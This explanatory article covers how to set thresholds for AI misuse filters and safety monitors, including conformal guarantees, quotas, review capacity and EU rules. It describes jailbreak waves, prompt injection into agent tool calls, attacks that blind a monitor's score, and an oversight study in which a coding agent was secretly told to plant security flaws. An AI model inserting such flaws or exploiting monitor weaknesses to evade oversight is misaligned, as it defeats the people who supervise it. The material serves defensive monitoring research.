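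Even with no calibration errors, the inequality requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ α. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 examples of the relevant class, a 0.1% limit needs 999, and a 0.01% limit needs 9,999. With fewer, the filter must flag nothing to meet a false-alarm limit, or flag everything to meet a miss limit. In the running example, finding 99 harmful requests by random sampling would mean labelling about 990,000 requests.

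### An average guarantee and a high-probability one

With 1,000 harmless examples and a 1% limit, conformal risk control leaves nine examples above the threshold, while the umbrella algorithm leaves four. The table compares the two methods in the running example, using the median threshold at each sample size and a 5% tolerance for the umbrella algorithm.

| Held-out harmless examples | Conformal: chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Conformal: catch rate | Umbrella: catch rate |
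|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 37% | 71% | cannot support the limit |
| 299 | 42% | 74% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 75% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 49% | 75% | 73% |

As the sample grows, the true false-alarm rate becomes more likely to exceed 1%, but typically by a smaller amount. With 99 examples, there is a 14% chance that the rate is above 2%, which would mean more than 20,000 false alarms a day. With 10,000 examples, the rate is rarely more than 0.2 percentage points from 1%.

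Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show this spread. They set a 10% limit on the share of tumour pixels that an image model missed, and repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), which applies the method to language models' reasoning, notes that a test result above the limit does not contradict a guarantee about the average.

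A developer who wants assurance about their own calibration set can use risk-controlling prediction sets, which Bates and colleagues introduced in 2021. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then chooses the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the limit. Learn-then-Test, from the same group, tests the hypothesis that each candidate setting breaks the limit and keeps only the settings for which that hypothesis is rejected. Because it runs many tests, it has to correct for their number or run them in a fixed order.

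The choice of confidence bound can greatly affect how much calibration data is needed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares three bounds. Hoeffding's bound allows for the largest possible variation in the errors, while the empirical Bernstein bound uses the variation in the sample. The betting bound treats the calibration data as a series of bets against the claim that the error rate is too high. Kotte's formulas imply that, to certify an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence when there are no calibration errors, Hoeffding's bound needs 18,445 examples and Bernstein's needs 862. An exact binomial calculation, like the umbrella algorithm's, needs 299. Across 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, Bernstein's 72 and the betting bound 80.

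### Errors that rise and fall with the threshold

False alarms and misses each move in only one direction as the threshold rises. Some other measures can go up or down, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that such a measure can exceed the limit set in their method by almost any amount. One example is the share of flags that are false. Another is the miss rate for timely flags, because Pramod and colleagues found that lowering the threshold can make a monitor's first flag come too early to count.

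*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof depends on stability, which means roughly that one extra example hardly changes the error at the chosen setting. A measure that moves in one direction is automatically stable, and some others are approximately stable. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) instead limits the developer to m candidate thresholds and proves that, with n examples, the error exceeds its target by an amount on the order of √(ln m ÷ n). With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about two percentage points, which is too much for a 1% limit.

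### Limiting one error does not make the other small

Schirmer and colleagues tested the average and high-probability guarantees on three data sets. The first contained step-by-step mathematics solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% right, and by a Mistral model, which got 26% right. The second contained conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave, and the third, FineHarm, contained single exchanges.

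Both methods kept false alarms within their limits on all three datasets, but the catch rates differed greatly. On FineHarm, where the scorer had trained on similar data, the monitor caught nearly all harmful text. On the conversations, where the scorer was a general-purpose safety classifier, the catch rate stayed below 80%. Catch rates differed even more between the two scores tested on mathematics.

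When the researchers limited misses instead, false alarms rose, especially for Claude's mostly correct solutions. A filter can therefore meet the guarantee while catching very little or stopping nearly everything. In one mathematics test, the limits ranged from 5% to 50%, which would be very loose for a service with a million requests a day.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. Their filter halts a conversation when a safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold only on malicious conversations, so that the filter stops a chosen share of attacks before the user sees a harmful reply. Halting early also counts as success, so raising the threshold never reduces the share of attacks stopped, and the proof applies.

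The guarantee held in their tests with as few as 15 malicious conversations, though with 15, the strictest miss limit it can guarantee is 1 in 16. The guarantee does not limit how many harmless conversations the filter halts. When the researchers instead allowed the filter to halt 5% of harmless conversations, it missed 3.4% of attacks by one automated attacker, 12.5% of those by another, and 47.2% of attacks written by people. Limiting misses to 5% on the human-written attacks would therefore have meant halting far more than 5% of harmless conversations. All three tests used models instructed to comply with harmful requests.

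### When the target is impossible without more interventions

A developer might want to limit the share of allowed requests that are harmful, instead of the share of harmful requests that the filter misses. Kotte studies this kind of target for language models that extract information, answer questions and classify text. If a model's error rate across all inputs, μ, is higher than the maximum error rate the developer will accept among the answers it gives, α, the model must withhold some answers.

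Let p be the share of answers the model gives. The answers it gives contribute at most αp to the overall error rate, and those it withholds contribute at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

share withheld ≥ (μ − α) ÷ (1 − α)

One large model in the study had a 24% error rate on a task of finding names in text. It would have to withhold at least 15.6% of its answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. On a set of questions where the models averaged 80% errors, the minimum was 78%. No calibration method can get below these minimums, and an imperfect score usually requires withholding more.

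The formula also sets a minimum intervention rate. During the jailbreak wave in the running example, 2% of requests are harmful. For only 1% of the requests that pass to be harmful, even a perfect filter would have to intervene on at least 1.01% of traffic, slightly above the 1% quota. The example filter would need about 1.15%. A developer who sets both a quota and a limit on the harm that remains may therefore find that no filter can meet both.

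### How adversaries and changing traffic break the guarantee

Exchangeability usually fails because future items differ from the calibration set. A change in the base rate alone does not break a limit on false alarms or misses, but new products and new kinds of attack can. An attacker who finds a wording that gets past the filter will send more like it, so later attacks are harder to catch than those in the calibration set.

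Zhang and colleagues' method requires whole conversations to be exchangeable, but not the messages within them, so an attacker may adapt from one message to the next. Conversations from red teams hired at random from a fixed pool meet this condition, but real attackers do not come from that pool. When the researchers calibrated the filter on some attack strategies and tested it on others, it stayed within its limit in most but not all cases.

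*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) examines what happens to thresholds after such changes. It studies AI agents that fill in the fields of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email, after reading text that may contain hidden instructions. The paper's filter gives each kind of field its own threshold. Recipients and payment accounts belong to a "target" group, which makes up about 12% of fields, so a 1% limit averaged over all fields could allow violations in about 8% of target fields.

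The researchers set a 2% limit for target fields, calibrated the filter, and left its thresholds unchanged for eight new combinations of attacks and models. Separate conformal thresholds for each kind of field stayed within the limit every time. Ordinary fixed thresholds for each kind of field did equally well, so conformal calibration was not the reason. A single conformal threshold for all fields met the limit in only 57.5% of cases.

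A harder test used attacks that did not leave the attacker's chosen value in the text the agent read. The score relied on finding that value, so its area under the ROC curve dropped from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. A single threshold calibrated on the old attacks now let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Calibrating a separate threshold for each kind of field on the new attacks reduced this to 0.04%, but the filter then changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

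That comparison changes both the number of thresholds and the data used to set them, so a separate test, in which the score gradually became noisier, is clearer evidence for recalibration. Violations eventually exceeded the 2% limit under fixed thresholds for each kind of field, while repeated recalibration kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. But recalibration needs labelled examples of the new conditions, which a developer facing a new attack may not have.

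The protection that the 2% limit gives also depends on how common attacks are, because the limit counts violations as a share of all target fields. In the benchmarks, 85% to 94% of those fields were attacked. If attacks affected only 1% of fields, a filter that allowed every attack would still meet the limit. Rahman and colleagues offer a version calibrated only on attacked fields, which avoids this problem.

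There is a general bound on how far an error rate can rise after a change:

new error rate ≤ α + total variation distance

The total variation distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new distributions. In the running example, if the mean harmless score rises by 0.5, this distance is 0.197. With a 1% limit, the bound allows a false-alarm rate of up to 20.7%, although the actual rate is 3.4%. The bound is therefore of little use unless the change is very small. If developers know how the traffic has changed, they can sometimes reweight the calibration examples to match. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) lists methods for several kinds of change.

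### Thresholds that adjust after each error

Online methods avoid the assumption of exchangeability by adjusting the filter as feedback arrives. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) changes the nominal error level from which it calculates each threshold. A simpler version moves the threshold itself. To limit false alarms, it applies this update after every harmless request:

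new threshold = old threshold + η × (error − α)

The error is 1 for a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a step of 0.01 and a 1% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 0.0099 and each harmless request that passes lowers it by 0.0001. Adding up the updates over T harmless requests gives

average error = α + (last threshold − first threshold) ÷ (η × T)

This follows from algebra, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the requests. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term shrinks towards zero and the average error approaches α.

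If the mean harmless score rises by 0.5, the threshold has to rise by about the same amount. With a step of 0.01, the update makes that adjustment after about 50 false alarms beyond the normal allowance, whereas a fixed threshold would produce about 24,000 extra false alarms a day. But the update works this quickly only if feedback is immediate. If reviewers label the flags a day later, those 24,000 false alarms will already have happened.

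A long-run average also allows very uneven behaviour. A filter could flag no harmless requests for 99 days and all of them on the hundredth, and still average 1%. According to the 2021 paper, its bound is nearly tight for the worst case just after the start, when errors can be most concentrated. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds guarantees for shorter periods, under some conditions on how smoothly the error rate changes with the setting.

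Feedback is much easier to get for false alarms than for misses. Reviewers can label the flagged requests, and treating everything that passed as harmless introduces little error when harm is rare. Controlling misses requires a report of each harmful request the filter let through. Random reviews of ordinary traffic seldom find one, so a filter that relied on them would hardly ever update.

Kotte tested adaptive updates on 16 transfers, in which a model moved from the data set used for calibration to a different one. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of the 16 transfers, both with a fixed threshold and with every step size Kotte tried for the adaptive method. The models were wrong on at least 40% of the new inputs, so meeting the limit would have required withholding at least a third of their answers. Adaptation worked better when the data changed over time within one source, where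 it cut the share of cases that exceeded the limit from 60% to 4%.

Kotte also proves that if a system learns whether an answer was right only when it releases that answer, and the data may change in any way, no method that ever releases an answer can guarantee the error limit at every moment. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld answers met the limit in all 16 transfers. It still released between 65% and 97% of answers where the target was achievable.

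### Calibrated conservatism in a coding agent

*Conformal Decision Theory* (2023) applies the same kind of update to decisions. It adjusts a conservatism setting rather than a threshold, tightening it after a harmful outcome and loosening it after a safe one. The system must be "eventually safe", meaning that some level of conservatism reliably keeps harm below the target. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which uses the method to control several agents, notes that the decision-maker must be able to observe the true outcome afterwards.

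Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested this on a coding agent. For each of 300 real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three possible fixes. The most thorough had a 50% chance of coming with a secret instruction to insert a security flaw. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each fix after seeing a few files from the project. The system then chose the fix with the highest value of

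usefulness − conservatism × penalty

The penalty measured how much the reviewers' scores for a fix differed from their scores for the simplest fix, which was always safe. After each choice, the system adjusted how conservative it was based on whether the chosen fix contained a planted flaw.

| Target for flawed fixes | Flawed fixes chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the simplest fix | 0% | 12.0% |
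| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed close to its target, but the benefit over always choosing the simplest fix was small. With a 5% target, the system solved 2.3 percentage points more problems, out of a possible gain of 17 points. Weak reviewers could control the flaw rate without identifying flaws well because the system could always fall back on a safe option.

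The chance of sabotage jumped from 20% to 80% for 100 problems and then fell back. With a 5% target, the flaw rates were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8% before, during and after the increase. A rival method based on majority votes had a flaw rate of 18.2% during the increase. This is good evidence that the updates can follow a sudden change when feedback is accurate and immediate.

The guarantee allows a run of early failures. Suppose conservatism starts at 0 and must reach 3 before the system becomes safe, with a step size of 0.3 and a 5% target. In the worst case, the first 11 choices are all harmful. Over 300 choices, the bound on the average rate of harmful choices is 5% plus 11 ÷ 300, or 8.7%. With a target of 0.01%, it would take 110,000 choices for those 11 failures to add no more than the target to the bound. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

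The update also loosens the setting after every safe choice, so over time the system tends to cause as much harm as the target allows. With a 1% target, the harm rate tends to return to 1% rather than stay below it, provided that looser settings do cause harm. An operator who wants no harmful outcomes at all needs another safeguard.

In the experiment, the researchers knew which fixes contained flaws because they had planted the flaws themselves. In real use, a reviewer or another model would have to find them. If that checker found only 60% of the flaws and made no false reports, the system would hold the reported rate near 5% while the true rate was about 8.3%. Delayed feedback is less harmful in the long run. If each outcome arrives at most D decisions late, the bound on the average rate over T decisions rises by D ÷ T, which shrinks as T grows.

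### Limiting the false share of flags

A developer may care most about precision, for example so that reviewers keep trusting the flags. Conformal selection limits the expected share of selections that are wrong, called the false discovery rate. *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022), by Jin and Candès, introduced the method for problems such as choosing which drug candidates to test further.

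One way to apply it to a filter is to compare each new request with n calibration requests known to be harmless:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration requests that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few harmless requests look as suspicious as the one being tested. The developer then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of all m new requests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × q ÷ m, and flags the first k requests. Here q is the permitted share of flags that are false. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, a complication that *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) discusses, but the procedure still controls the false discovery rate. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) shows that the procedure amounts to choosing a threshold on the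 score.

In the running example, this threshold moves in the opposite direction from a quota's when harm becomes more common.

| Rule | Threshold, 100 harmful requests a day | Threshold, 20,000 harmful requests a day | Interventions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% quota | 2.33 | 3.11 | 10,000, then 10,000 |
| 1% false-alarm rate | 2.33 | 2.33 | 10,074, then 24,800 |
| At most half of flags false | 4.25 | 2.15 | 22, then about 31,500 |

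When harm is rare, most suspicious requests are false alarms, so the rule flags very few of them. During the jailbreak wave, it can flag many more and still be right about half the time. The share of harmful requests it catches rises from 11% to 80%, while the share the quota catches falls from 75% to 45%. But the number of interventions under the rule rises more than a thousandfold, so controlling precision alone does not prevent reviewers from being overloaded.

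The rule also needs a lot of calibration data when harm is rare. Flagging 22 of a million requests with a limit of one half requires their p-values to be no larger than 0.000011, which takes about 91,000 harmless examples. According to *Revamping Conformal Selection With Optimal Power* (2025), methods based on conformal p-values also tend to miss more than necessary because the p-values are conservative. The paper proposes a selection procedure that doesn't use them.

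Like the basic conformal guarantee, the limit on false flags holds on average. On a day with no harmful requests, every flag is false, so a limit of one half means the filter can flag requests on at most half of such days. Like an exact quota, the selection rule also has to wait for a whole batch of requests before ranking them.

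## Which rule fits which kind of intervention?

When harmful requests become more common, a limit on the share of flags that are false lowers the threshold, a quota raises it, and a limit on the false alarm rate or miss rate leaves it unchanged. To judge which response is right, a developer has to compare the harm of missing a harmful request with the downside of intervening.

### The threshold that minimises expected cost

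Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per item as

expected cost = base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold slightly adds a few borderline requests to the flags. If a share p of them is harmful, flagging one saves p × the cost of a miss on average, and costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. At the best threshold these two amounts are equal, which means that

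cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm = harmless requests per harmful request ÷ likelihood ratio at the threshold

A rule's threshold implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one miss. This number is about 830 for the 1% quota and 15,400 for the 5% miss limit. During the jailbreak wave, it falls to about 0.4 under the quota and 4 under the 1% false-alarm limit, although a missed request does as much harm as before.

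A developer who kept the price constant would do something quite different. The best threshold in the example is

threshold = 1.5 + ln(harmless requests per harmful request ÷ price of a miss) ÷ 3

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the threshold is 2.27 on an ordinary day and 0.49 during the wave. At 0.49, the filter would catch 99.4% of harmful requests but also flag about 304,000 (31%) of the harmless ones. The total harm from misses and false alarms would be equivalent to about 430,000 false alarms, compared with about 5 million if the threshold stayed at 2.326.

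Few services could stop a third of their harmless traffic, though. The formula gives every false alarm the same weight, but the 300,000th probably does more harm than the first if customers start to leave. The formula also needs an estimate of the base rate, which is hard to get when harm is rare.

The harm assigned to each kind of error is often a guess. Feng and colleagues mention a convention for when the harm is unknown, which weights an error on the rare class more heavily in proportion to its rarity. In the example, a miss would count as much as 9,999 false alarms on an ordinary day and 49 during the wave. The threshold would be 1.5 in both cases, and the filter would flag 6.7% of harmless requests. This convention is convenient, but there is no reason the damage from a cyberattack should depend on how many other people are attempting one.

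A developer can more easily defend a range than an exact number for how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. If the developer believes the number is between 500 and 5,000, the threshold on an ordinary day should be between 1.73 and 2.50. The 1% quota sets a threshold inside that range, but the 5% miss limit does not.

The harm from a mistake can also vary from item to item. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $5,000 payment if it is above 2.3%. An AI company could similarly set a lower threshold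 for requests about pathogens than for requests about spam.

### The shadow price of review capacity

A shadow price is the value of having one more unit of a scarce resource, which under a quota is interventions. An extra intervention would go to the request just below the threshold, so the expected number of additional harmful requests caught equals the probability that this request is harmful. That probability is 0.12% on an ordinary day and 72% during the wave. Catching one more harmful request therefore takes, on average, about 830 extra interventions on an ordinary day and 1.4 during the wave.

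The same quantity appears when the developer solves the problem formally. To catch as many harmful requests as possible with K interventions, the developer maximises

harmful requests caught − λ × (interventions − K)

Flagging a request with probability of harm p adds p to the expected catches and subtracts λ for the place it uses, so the best rule flags every request with p above λ. The multiplier λ, called the shadow price, takes the value at which the flagged requests fill the K places.

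*UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models whose mistakes differ in severity, similarly proves that limiting the number of unnecessary refusals has the same effect as a fixed penalty on each one. This limit counts only refusals of questions the model could have answered, so it corresponds to a limit on false alarms. A quota also counts correct interventions, which makes sense when a person has to spend time on every intervention.

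Suppose that a missed request does $10,000 of harm, a review costs $20, and reviewers recognise every harmful request they see. On an ordinary day, the last review in the 1% quota prevents about $12 of expected harm, so the company is reviewing slightly too much. During the wave, it prevents about $7,200, so the company should pay for overtime. A fixed quota is correct only at the base rate where the last review prevents as much expected harm as it costs.

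*Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) notes that the shadow price of a resource is zero when the resource is not fully used. If misuse stopped, the developer would want fewer interventions than the quota allows, and the unused capacity would have no value. A quota therefore works better as a ceiling than as a target that the filter must fill.

Crowding also affects the reviews that do take place. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people checking AI-written drafts, where each extra minute of checking removes a fixed proportion of the remaining avoidable risk but delays everything else in the queue. As the queue gets busier, it becomes rational to skip more drafts and spend less time on the others. This result is theoretical, but it means that overloaded reviewers could miss more harm even without alarm fatigue.

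### When a quota is the better choice

A quota works best when review capacity is fixed. Provost and Fawcett describe a workforce that can process K cases. If the system sends fewer, people sit idle, and if it sends more, some cases go unread. Hiring is rarely possible at short notice. A quota also needs no labels, and it lets a company predict both its review costs and the share of users it will disturb.

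A quota lets the most harm through when there is the most of it, which is the main objection to using one. In the running example, the catch rate falls from 75% to 45% during the wave. But a false-alarm limit would not help if the company can review only 10,000 requests a day. Reviewers would receive 24,800 flags, about 15,000 of them harmful. If they read the flags in order of arrival, they would see about 6,000 harmful requests before reaching their limit. Under the quota they see 9,100, because they receive only the highest-scoring requests. They could get the same result under the false-alarm limit by reading the highest scores first, but they would then be using a quota in practice.

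This reply works only for interventions that use up something scarce. A computer can block 24,800 requests about as easily as 10,000. A company that puts a quota on automatic blocks misses harmful requests it could have caught, to save capacity it does not need.

A change in the quota or in traffic may call for a different filter as well as a different threshold. In the wave, the quota lowers the false-alarm rate from about 1% to 0.09%, and the filter with the highest catch rate at 1% may not have the highest at 0.09%. Provost and Fawcett recommend keeping every classifier that is best under some combination of costs and base rates, and choosing among them once those are known.

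### When an error limit is the better choice

A fixed error rate suits harms that a company is unwilling to let through just because its quota is full. It also treats the same request the same way from day to day, whatever other users send.

An error limit gives users consistency, but its average benefit to harmless users is easy to overstate. A 1% quota also keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 1%, even when harmless traffic starts to look more suspicious.

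Outsiders can also test an error limit. Suppose a company promises a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, and an auditor sends the filter 1,000 representative harmless requests. If the filter flags 20, the promise is probably false, because a filter with a 1% rate would flag 20 or more only about 0.3% of the time. An auditor checking a quota would need access to the company's traffic, and the result would not measure errors.

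A promised error rate is only as reliable as the calibration set behind it. This is a serious problem for limits on misses, because real harmful examples are scarce. A company can partly address it by making a narrower promise, such as missing at most 5% of a named collection of attacks. Others can then check that promise and show if it is too narrow. The problem is smaller for limits on false alarms, because harmless examples are plentiful and a developer can collect new ones after a product changes.

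### Blocks, fallbacks, questions and reviews

The choice depends mostly on what a false alarm costs and whether an intervention uses up a scarce resource.

| Intervention | Cost of a false alarm | Scarce resource | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | The user loses the answer or the task | None | False-alarm limit, or miss limit for catastrophic harm |
| Fallback to a weaker model | The user gets a worse answer | Usually none | Looser false-alarm limit |
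| Question to the user | An interruption | That user's attention | Cap on questions per session |
| Human review | Reviewer's time, and perhaps a delay | Reviewers' minutes | Quota in minutes |

For automatic blocks, which error to limit depends on how severe the harm is. If one miss were as bad as a million false alarms, the best threshold in the running example would be about −0.03, and the filter would flag just over half of harmless requests. No general service could flag that many, but a company can within one subject. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, saying that it accepted many false positives because misuse could be catastrophic.

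Knowing who is asking can reduce false alarms for harmless users. Anthropic explains that high-risk cybersecurity work such as penetration testing is legitimate or harmful depending on who does it and with what authorisation. The company also has a programme that gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on some models. Suppose verified users are ten times less likely than others to send harmful requests. If one miss is as bad as 830 false alarms, the best threshold for verified users rises from 2.33 to 3.10. Their false-alarm rate then falls from 1% to 0.1%, but the share of their harmful requests that the filter catches also falls, from 75% to 46%. If a verified expert could do more damage than an ordinary user, a miss should count for more and the threshold should rise by less.

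A fallback justifies a lower threshold than a block because a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a weaker model. If a false alarm is a fifth as bad as it would be with a block, the best threshold falls from 2.33 to 1.79. The filter then flags 3.6% of harmless requests and catches 89% of harmful ones. But the weaker model may still help an attacker. If it gives half as much help as the stronger one, each catch prevents only half the harm, and the best threshold rises to about 2.02.

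When the filter intervenes by asking the user a question, it draws on that person's limited attention. A quota of 1% across a whole service could give a few users dozens of questions an hour while most users get none. A cap per session avoids this. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured for its coding agent's classifier, fewer than one in 1,000 sessions with 100 checked actions would have more than three false alarms, if alarms were independent. A cap of three questions would rarely matter except in sessions where alarms cluster.

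Once the agent has used up its questions, it should stop or skip any further flagged actions. If it went ahead without asking, an attacker could use up the questions on harmless actions and then get it to take a harmful one. Questions about actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, should not count towards the cap.

A high score alone is a poor guide to which flags human reviewers should read first. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), large social media platforms order their review queues by giving each post a value based on how many people are likely to see it, how severe the violation would be and how long the review would take. An AI company could similarly rank flags by expected harm prevented per minute of review. Suppose one request has a 10% chance of being harmful, a severity of 100 and a review time of 20 minutes, which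 gives 0.5 per minute. Another has a 40% chance, a severity of 10 and a review time of 4 minutes, which gives 1 per minute. Reviewers should read the second request before the first, even though its expected harm is lower (4 versus 10).

### Blocking the top scores and reviewing the next ones

A service can use more than one rule. In the running example, suppose the filter automatically blocks requests that score above 3.72, the threshold set by a 0.01% false-alarm limit, and reviewers check the 1,000 highest-scoring requests below that threshold each day. On an ordinary day, the filter blocks 24 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, and reviewers receive another 24 harmful ones. The table assumes that reviewers recognise 60% of the harmful requests they see.

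| Harmful requests stopped per day | 100 harmful requests | 20,000 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reviews only | 28 | 600 |
| Automatic blocks and 1,000 reviews | 38 | 5,300 |

The combination does far better during the wave because the number of automatic blocks can grow. However, about 100 harmless users a day lose an answer without anyone checking the decision. An appeal process would help them, but reviewing appeals would use some of the 1,000 places.

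### A quota with an overflow rule

If the threshold is fixed and review capacity is limited, unread flags pile up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that receive large volumes of AI-written submissions, gives the backlog as

next backlog = max(0, backlog + new work − capacity)

Suppose the filter normally sends reviewers about 900 flags a day and they can read 1,000. A jailbreak wave raises that to roughly 10,000 flags a day for three days, leaving a backlog of about 27,000. Once flags return to normal, the reviewers can clear only 100 of the backlog a day, so they need about nine months to finish. If the filter normally sent 1,000 flags a day, they would never clear it.

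The proposal caps total reviewer time, for example at 100 hours a week. Submissions enter the queue directly if they score below a set level and come from verified submitters who are within their allowance. For other submissions, the submitter must first bear a cost that grows with the score. The cap protects reviewers even if the score is inaccurate, because it applies to the time they spend. For an AI service, charging users whose requests look suspicious would be unfair to security testers, but delaying accounts that trigger many flags or lowering their usage limits might be acceptable.

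A simpler overflow rule sends flagged requests above review capacity to a weaker model. With a threshold of 3.104 and 1,000 reviews, the wave in the running example leaves about 9,100 flagged requests without a review. Since 90% of them are harmful, refusing them all would be easy to defend. If the overflow instead came from a rise of 0.5 in the mean score of harmless requests, about 3,650 requests would go without a review. Nearly all of them would be harmless, so refusing them would be badly wrong. Sending the overflow to a weaker model is reasonable in both cases, at least until the company knows which one it faces.

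Developers can test such rules before using them. *QUEST* (2021) simulates a content moderation system's review queues to predict the effect of changing a threshold, because efficient use of reviewers' time depends on the thresholds across all queues and markets. A developer could replay last month's flags with an added surge of flags and see how long the most severe cases would wait.

### An alert when the intervention rate drifts

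With a fixed threshold of 2.326, the example filter should flag about 10,074 requests a day. If requests are independent, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 100. An operator could set an alert for days when the count differs from the expected number by more than 300.

Harmful requests would have to rise from 100 to about 500 a day to trigger this alert. But a rise of just 0.011 in the mean score of harmless requests would also trigger it, because there are so many of them. Most alerts would therefore come from harmless changes, such as a new product or an exam season. A practical limit would have to be wider than 300, because real traffic varies by weekday and heavy users send many similar requests.

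Labelling a random sample of flags shows whether misuse has risen or harmless traffic has changed. In a full jailbreak wave, about 12 of 20 sampled flags would be harmful. If harmless scores had risen by 0.5 instead, probably none would be. Smaller changes require more labels to identify. For a change just large enough to trigger the alert, 200 sampled flags would contain about 7 harmful requests if misuse had risen, and 1 or 2 if harmless traffic had changed.

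Appeals are another clue. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examines a spike in Meta's enforcement figures, which could have meant either more bad content or more wrongful removals. If wrongful removals had caused it, more users should have appealed, but the number of appeals stayed level. The share of appeals that succeed is also informative. Appeals work poorly as a check on fallbacks that users never notice.

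### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with errors mainly by requiring disclosure. According to the European Commission, providers of intermediary services, such as hosting services and online platforms, have had to report on their content moderation at least once a year since 17 February 2024. The reports include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Very large platforms report twice a year, and small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. The duty covers a filter on an AI model only if the company provides an intermediary service and uses the filter to moderate content on that service.

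The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a template for these reports, in which companies must give the accuracy, precision and recall (the catch rate) of each type of automated system. The template mentions the miss rate and the false-positive rate only as examples of further indicators. The first reports in the common format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

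Readers may learn little from these three required figures about how a filter treats harmless users. Accuracy is almost useless when harm is rare, since switching off the example filter would raise accuracy from 99.0% to 99.99%. Precision and recall are better, but readers also need the base rate to work out the false-alarm rate. With 90% precision and 80% recall, the false-alarm rate is 0.09% if 1% of items are harmful and 0.009% if 0.1% are.

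The template includes a measure of how much illegal or prohibited content users see, such as its share of all views. That helps, although a share of views is different from a share of items. The template also includes the number of moderation decisions that companies reversed after complaints. It lists recall "for automatically removed content", but nobody can calculate recall from removed content alone, because the denominator includes the harmful items that the filter missed.

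*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. The article does not prescribe an error rate or a measure, so a provider may be able to choose a measure that makes its system look better.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can oversee these systems effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. But *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that, because the law focuses on providers, it does not adequately address design and context as causes of that bias. The number of alerts each reviewer receives is part of that context, and Article 14 sets no limit on it.

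For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. This is a cascade in which both reviewers have to agree. If each independently confirms 95% of correct matches and 10% of wrong ones, together they confirm about 90% of the correct matches and 1% of the wrong ones. The rule therefore protects people from false alarms but causes more misses.

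Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The first date was originally 2 August 2026, as National Law Review reports, and was delayed partly because technical standards were late.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, controlling access to credit, and safety components in critical infrastructure. A misuse filter on a general chatbot is not listed. A filter that decides whether an AI agent may change settings on a power grid might count as a safety component, and if it did, its operator would need people who can override it.
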